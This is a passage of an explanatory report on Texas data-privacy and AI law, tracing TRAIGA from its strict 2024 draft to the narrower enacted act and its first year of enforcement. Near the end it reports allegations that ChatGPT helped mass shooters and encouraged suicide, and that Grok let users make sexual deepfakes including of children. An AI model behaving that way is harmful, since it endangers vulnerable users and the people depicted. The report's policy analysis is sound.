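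The Legislature did not accept most of Consumer Reports' other requests. The group wanted to end the small business exemption because small companies can hold a great deal of data. It cited Cambridge Analytica, which had 107 employees when the scandal broke over its harvesting of 87 million people's information. Capriglione's office defended the exemption as a way to avoid "arbitrary" revenue cutoffs and minimum numbers of consumers. This is not very convincing, since the federal definition of a small business itself uses limits on revenue or staff that vary by industry. The bill's supporters also made a stronger argument, that small firms would struggle to pay for compliance.

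Consumer Reports also objected that companies could charge people more for opting out. Capriglione listed a ban on retaliation among the bill's five main rights, but the final act still lets a company offer a different price to someone who has opted out.

Consumer Reports wanted some form of private right of action and no cure period, or at least one that expired. It argued that companies would have little reason to obey the law before the state caught them, and that the attorney general would waste money on cases that went nowhere. Supporters answered that the attorney general would hold companies accountable and that consumers could complain through the office's website. The office estimated it would need 12 more full-time staff.

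Industry's main complaint was that the bill didn't follow other states' laws closely enough. Texas Scorecard also reported criticism that the bill was vague and costly. But businesses now largely supported it. TechNet and the Texas Association of Business, which had opposed the 2019 bill, testified for this one alongside Microsoft, according to the House Research Organization's *Regulating the collection and processing of certain personal data* (2023). RELX registered its support. Only two people testified against the bill. One was named Steve Perkins, apparently the same person who had earlier criticized the council.

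The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *State HB4 Texas Data Privacyand Security Act TX House* (2023) praised Capriglione for working with "all stakeholders" and matching other states' laws. Three years earlier, the Chamber's legal reform arm had urged the advisory council to rule out private lawsuits. The spread of similar laws to other states probably helped the bill, as did its powerful joint authors. But industry's change of position is hard to explain without Capriglione's changes to the text. He had dropped general consent and the strict AI rule, and added a cure period and an explicit ban on private suits.

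### Enforcement and the Allstate case

The act took effect on 1 July 2024. Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Republican, soon opened an investigation of 15 technology companies under the act and a separate law on children's online safety, according to White & Case's *Texas Attorney General's Landmark Privacy Lawsuit Signals New Era*. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of enforcement because a company that fixes a violation in time is not sued.

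On 13 January 2025 Paxton announced a suit against the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity. It was the first suit by a state attorney general under a comprehensive privacy law, according to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). The state alleged that Arity paid app developers to include software that tracked where people drove and how they moved, and that it collected data on more than 45 million people nationwide without proper consent. The state also alleged that Allstate and other insurers used the data to justify higher premiums.

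Paxton's office sent Arity a warning letter before the suit, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Takes Action Against Allstate for Unlawful Data Collection*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data* reports that Allstate responded to the suit by saying that Arity helped people get accurate insurance prices "after they consent" and that it followed the law.

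On 10 April 2025, Judge Vince Santini dismissed both companies in a one-page order because neither was headquartered or incorporated in Texas, as Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) and MLex's *Texas court lacks jurisdiction over Allstate, subsidiary, judge says* (2025) reported. The Texas court therefore never decided who was right about consent.

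The state appealed the ruling on Arity, and the 15th Court of Appeals heard arguments on 21 May 2026. Arity's lawyer said Paxton should have sued in Illinois. Chief Justice Scott Brister scoffed at the argument that the company's actions were too remote from Texas, but the justices seemed split, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026).

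The question also affects companies other than Arity. The act covers out-of-state companies whose products Texans use, but it is much harder to enforce if Texas courts can't hear cases against them. Because the act has no private right of action, Texans can't sue under it themselves if the attorney general's suits fail.

In November 2026, voters removed all three Republican justices on the 15th Court, according to Leggio's *Texas Appeals Court Cancels Oral Arguments in Challenge to Hemp Rules* (2026). Their successors will inherit any appeal still undecided when they take office. Democrat Nathan Johnson won the election for attorney general the same day, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*, and will become the act's only enforcer.

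## Writing the Texas AI act, 2023 to 2026

Capriglione's first AI law, House Bill 2060, set up a council to study the AI that state agencies developed, bought or used. The law, which he passed in the same session as the privacy act, did not regulate companies. Senator Tan Parker sponsored it in the Senate, and Governor Abbott signed it on 12 June 2023, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Establishes New Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2023).

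The council had seven seats. Under the Texas Legislature's *Tex. Gov't Code § 2054.622*, the Speaker chose a House member, the lieutenant governor chose a senator, and DIR's executive director took a seat or sent someone else. The governor chose the other four, including an academic specializing in ethics and another in AI. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Four To Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2024) names them as former US attorney John Bash, Mark Stone, Dean Teffer and Angela Wilkins.

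Capriglione and Parker co-chaired the council, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF Commends Governor Greg Abbott, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick*. The council had to inventory agencies' AI and decide whether the state needed a code of ethics for it. The foundation, a conservative think tank, welcomed this because agencies had been using AI for years to make decisions about taxpayers with little transparency.

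In 2024 Phelan also made Capriglione chair of the House select committee on AI, which studied the use of AI in business as well as government. By that October, Capriglione had a draft law that covered both.

### The October 2024 draft

Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, the draft he sent to stakeholders, was by far the strictest version of TRAIGA. It exempted small businesses, using the same federal definition as the privacy act. For everyone else, most of the rules concerned "high-risk" AI systems. A system was high-risk if it made, or contributed to, a "consequential decision", meaning one that significantly affected a Texan's access to things like jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care or education, or the cost or terms of those things.

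The companies involved had different duties:

- Developers had to give business customers a written report on a system's limits, training data and risks. They also had to keep detailed records of the data they used to train generative AI.
- Distributors had to withdraw a system if they had reason to think it broke the law.
- Deployers, the businesses that put a system to use, had to assess it twice a year and assign competent people to oversee its decisions. They had 10 days to report discrimination.

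All three had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which the draft defined as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavored people because of their race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. An employer or lender could therefore have broken the law without intending to discriminate. Colorado's 2024 AI act used many of the same terms.

The draft also banned seven uses of AI, including harmful manipulation by subliminal or deceptive techniques, social scoring, and collecting people's biometric identifiers from the internet. Consumers could sue to stop a banned use and recover their legal costs, but not damages.

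Developers had good reason to object to this draft. The assessments would have cost money even when a system worked well, and almost any role in a consequential decision made a system high-risk. The draft exempted spreadsheets, databases and similar tools only when they did not contribute to such a decision, and in those cases they did not need an exemption.

Some of the bans were also far too broad. One covered any system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without express consent, whatever its purpose. It could have covered nearly every chatbot, since a chatbot can guess from a message that the writer is upset. Another covered any system capable of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes, which could include a general-purpose image generator even if its developer had tried hard to make it safe.

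### House Bills 1709 and 149

Capriglione fixed some of these problems in House Bill 1709, which he filed on 23 December 2024 and now called the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The bill dropped the emotion ban and the consumer suits. A system was now high-risk only if it was likely to change the outcome of a decision and carried more weight than any other factor. But the bill kept the ban on systems capable of producing illegal images and most of the duties on business, and it raised the fines.

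Capriglione made much bigger changes in House Bill 149. He filed it on 14 March 2025, according to the policy database AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). By then he chaired the DOGE committee. His *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* no longer had a high-risk category or the reports, assessments and risk policies that came with it. Most of the remaining bans depended on intent.

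The new bill also banned online platforms from using AI to remove, demote or demonetize users because of their political speech. Neither earlier version had this ban, and the final act leaves it out. The act also drops a consumer's right to appeal an AI decision, which had been in all three of Capriglione's versions.

| | October 2024 draft | House Bill 1709 | House Bill 149 as filed | House Bill 149 as enacted |
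|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small businesses | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Assessments by deployers | Twice a year | Yearly | None | None |
| Discrimination | Unlawful treatment or impact | Unlawful discrimination | Intent required | Intent required |
| Right to appeal an AI decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consumer suits | Over banned uses | None | None | Ruled out |
| Cure period | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
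| Fine for an ordinary uncured violation | $5,000–$10,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | $10,000–$12,000 | $10,000–$12,000 |
| Fine for an uncurable violation | $40,000–$100,000 | $80,000–$200,000 | $80,000–$200,000 | $80,000–$200,000 |
| Fine per day for continuing | $1,000–$20,000 | $2,000–$40,000 | $2,000–$40,000 | $2,000–$40,000 |

The House passed House Bill 149 on 23 April 2025 by 146 votes to 3. The Senate amended it and passed it 31 to 0 on 23 May. A week later the House accepted the Senate's changes by 121 votes to 17. Abbott signed the act on 22 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

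### What the act prohibits

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* places its clearest limits on government. State and local bodies may not use AI for social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or violates people's rights. They also may not use biometric data, or images gathered from the internet, to identify someone without consent if gathering that material would violate the person's rights. Government agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even when that is obvious. Public universities and hospital districts are exempt from the limits on government bodies.

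Private companies have far less to do. Health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in their treatment. Otherwise, the act mostly tells companies what not to do. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system:

- in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, other self-harm, violence or crime
- with the sole intent of violating people's constitutional rights
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group.

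The act also bans developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. It bans intentionally making a chatbot that holds sexual conversations while posing as a child.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, although agencies can penalize the professionals and businesses they license once a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended a penalty. As under the privacy act, companies get time to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. The AI act presumes that a company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise, and a company is not liable when someone else misuses its system.

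### A hiring tool under both texts

Suppose a large Texas employer uses software that interviews job applicants by chat and scores their answers. The software learned from records of past hires, most of them men, and it gives women lower scores, though nobody intended it to.

Under the October draft, the software would have been high-risk because its scores contributed to hiring decisions. The employer would have had to tell applicants that they were dealing with AI and what factors it would consider. The employer would also have had to check the software for discrimination twice a year and have a competent person oversee its decisions.

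If the gap in scores proved unlawful, the employer would have had to suspend the software and notify the authorities and the affected applicants. The attorney general could have fined the employer if it failed to fix the problem within 30 days. A rejected applicant could have appealed and asked for an explanation but could not have sued under the draft, which let consumers sue only over the banned uses.

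House Bill 1709 still listed jobs among the consequential decisions, but it defined a consumer as someone acting "only in an individual or household context", not an employment one. An employer could therefore have argued that the bill didn't protect job applicants.

Under the enacted law, this employer has probably done nothing wrong. It owes applicants no notice, assessment or explanation. The ban on discrimination protects applicants only against intentional discrimination, and the act states that unequal results alone do not prove intent. If the employer had asked the vendor for software that favored men, it would have broken the law, and the attorney general would have had to give it 60 days to fix the violation.

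The case is harder when an employer discovers the gap and keeps using the software. Its knowledge would be some evidence of intent, but a court would have to decide whether that was enough to prove it. TRAIGA does not replace ordinary employment discrimination law, so the applicant can still sue under that.

### Changes to biometric and privacy law

TRAIGA also amends two older Texas laws. The first requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing their fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, or hand or face geometry for a commercial purpose. TRAIGA makes clear that a photograph on the internet does not count as consent unless the person in it made it public.

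The act exempts AI development and training from the state's older biometric law, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. The older law therefore no longer stops a company from training an image generator on people's faces without their consent. If the company later uses the same data for a commercial purpose the exemptions don't cover, the older law's penalties and rules on destroying the data apply.

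The second is Capriglione's own privacy act. The October draft and House Bill 1709 would have let consumers find out whether and why a company was using their data in AI, and opt out of the sale of their data for that purpose. Companies would have had to mention AI in their privacy notices. The enacted version makes one small change to the act, requiring contractors that process personal data for a company to help it protect the data its AI systems hold. TRAIGA also uses the privacy act's definition of a "dark pattern", a deceptive design that steers people's choices.

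The Legislature periodically reviews whether a state agency should continue to exist. These reviews already covered the agency's cybersecurity, and they must now cover its use of AI. DIR must also collect information on AI when it surveys agencies' technology.

### The sandbox and the council

The act sets up a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without the state license it would normally need. DIR runs the program and can extend a test for good cause. The applicant must describe the system, its likely effects on consumers and a plan for dealing with harm, and then report every quarter. DIR and the agency that would normally regulate the business must both approve the test, but they can't waive TRAIGA's own bans.

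The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council is separate from the 2023 advisory council. The governor appoints three of its seven members, and the lieutenant governor and the Speaker appoint two each. It advises the Legislature, trains public employees, and looks for laws that hinder innovation. It can also study whether technology companies have too much influence over regulation or use AI to censor users and competitors.

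The October draft let the council adopt standards for ethical AI development, but under the enacted law it cannot issue any binding rule or guidance. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* describes the council as helping to "support innovation and oversee compliance", but the council has little power to oversee compliance.

### Innovation, risk and the charge that the act asks too little

The statement of intent in the same analysis presents the bill as a way to protect safety, rights and privacy "while encouraging the safe advancement of AI technology". Capriglione's drafts had always listed responsible development as their first purpose, but he changed which risks he thought justified a burden on business. He began with hidden bias in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. By March 2025 he was more concerned with deliberate abuse, government surveillance and political censorship.

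This is also the main difference from Colorado's law. The legal publisher Best Lawyers says TRAIGA "prohibits conduct rather than prescribing process", and argues that compliance work in Texas will therefore stay useful longer than in Colorado or California. A company does not have to redo its paperwork whenever a regulator changes the required form.

The best objection to the final act is that it does little about the harms most likely to occur. Bias in software usually comes from careless design or poor data, not from intent to discriminate. Intentional discrimination in hiring and child sexual abuse material were already illegal, so in these areas TRAIGA mostly gives the attorney general another way to punish violations.

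A late change to the bill strengthens the objection. Under House Bill 149 as filed, a company could defend itself by showing that it "discovers and cures" a violation through testing, user feedback or internal review. The enacted version requires only that the company "discovers" it. On a literal reading, a company that found a violation in its own tests and did nothing could escape liability. A court might reject that reading, since companies are expected to cure violations under other parts of the act.

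Companies that rely on internal reviews for this protection have to follow a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Best Lawyers points out that the protection is of little use without documentation, even though TRAIGA does not require companies to keep records. The attorney general can also demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance and safeguards. Careful companies may therefore do some of the work that the October draft would have required, though careless ones have much less reason to do it.

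### The first year

TRAIGA took effect while the federal government was trying to restrain state AI laws. In May 2025, as the Texas Legislature was finishing the bill, the US House voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most such laws. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

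The order criticized Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, an idea central to Capriglione's first draft. TRAIGA is a less obvious target because of its intent test. TRAIGA also places a similar limit on Texas cities and counties by overriding any local rule on the use of AI.

State agencies have made some progress in carrying out the act. DIR added questions about AI to its 2026 review of agencies' technology, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. It also published a standard notice that agencies can use to tell people they are dealing with AI. But in the summer of 2026, a DIR official told the agency's board that appointments to the AI council were still pending, GovTech reported. If no members are appointed before January, a new governor, lieutenant governor and Speaker will choose all seven.

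Abbott did fill a different body with a similar name. In November 2025 he appointed eight people to the Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025).

Enforcement started slowly by design. Under TRAIGA, the attorney general can demand information from a company after receiving a complaint through a page on the office's website, but the act did not require that page until 1 September 2026. The 60-day cure period may also keep some cases out of public view.

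Paxton's biggest AI case seems to rest on laws other than the Texas AI act. On 23 October 2026 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County. He claimed that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and got minors addicted (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). He asked the court to make OpenAI block minors from using its product and get an outside evaluator's approval for new models, which went further than even Capriglione's first draft of the act.

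TRAIGA bans AI that encourages suicide or violence, but Klibanoff does not mention the act, and Kite's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (2026) describes the suit as a consumer protection case. Paxton would have reason to prefer that route, because under TRAIGA he would have to give OpenAI 60 days' notice and show that it had intentionally aimed to encourage the harm. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) explains that the consumer protection statute is broad and flexible, and lets him take sworn testimony before suing.

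Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, illustrates another gap. Klibanoff reports that it was criticized for letting users make pornographic deepfakes, including of children, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk, who was helping to fund Paxton's US Senate campaign. The October draft would probably have covered Grok, because it banned systems capable of producing such images. The enacted ban almost certainly doesn't, because making them is not Grok's sole purpose.

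The incoming attorney general, Nathan Johnson, and the new governor have promised more regulation of industry and more consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. Any change to TRAIGA will still have to pass the Republican Senate. On 9 November, legislators began filing bills for the 2027 session (Cobler 2026, *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*), and they filed more than 1,200 that day (Ardary 2026, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*).

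One of the new proposals, House Bill 914, would make businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. Capriglione had proposed a similar duty for high-risk systems in 2024 and dropped it the following March. He will not be in the House when it considers the bill.
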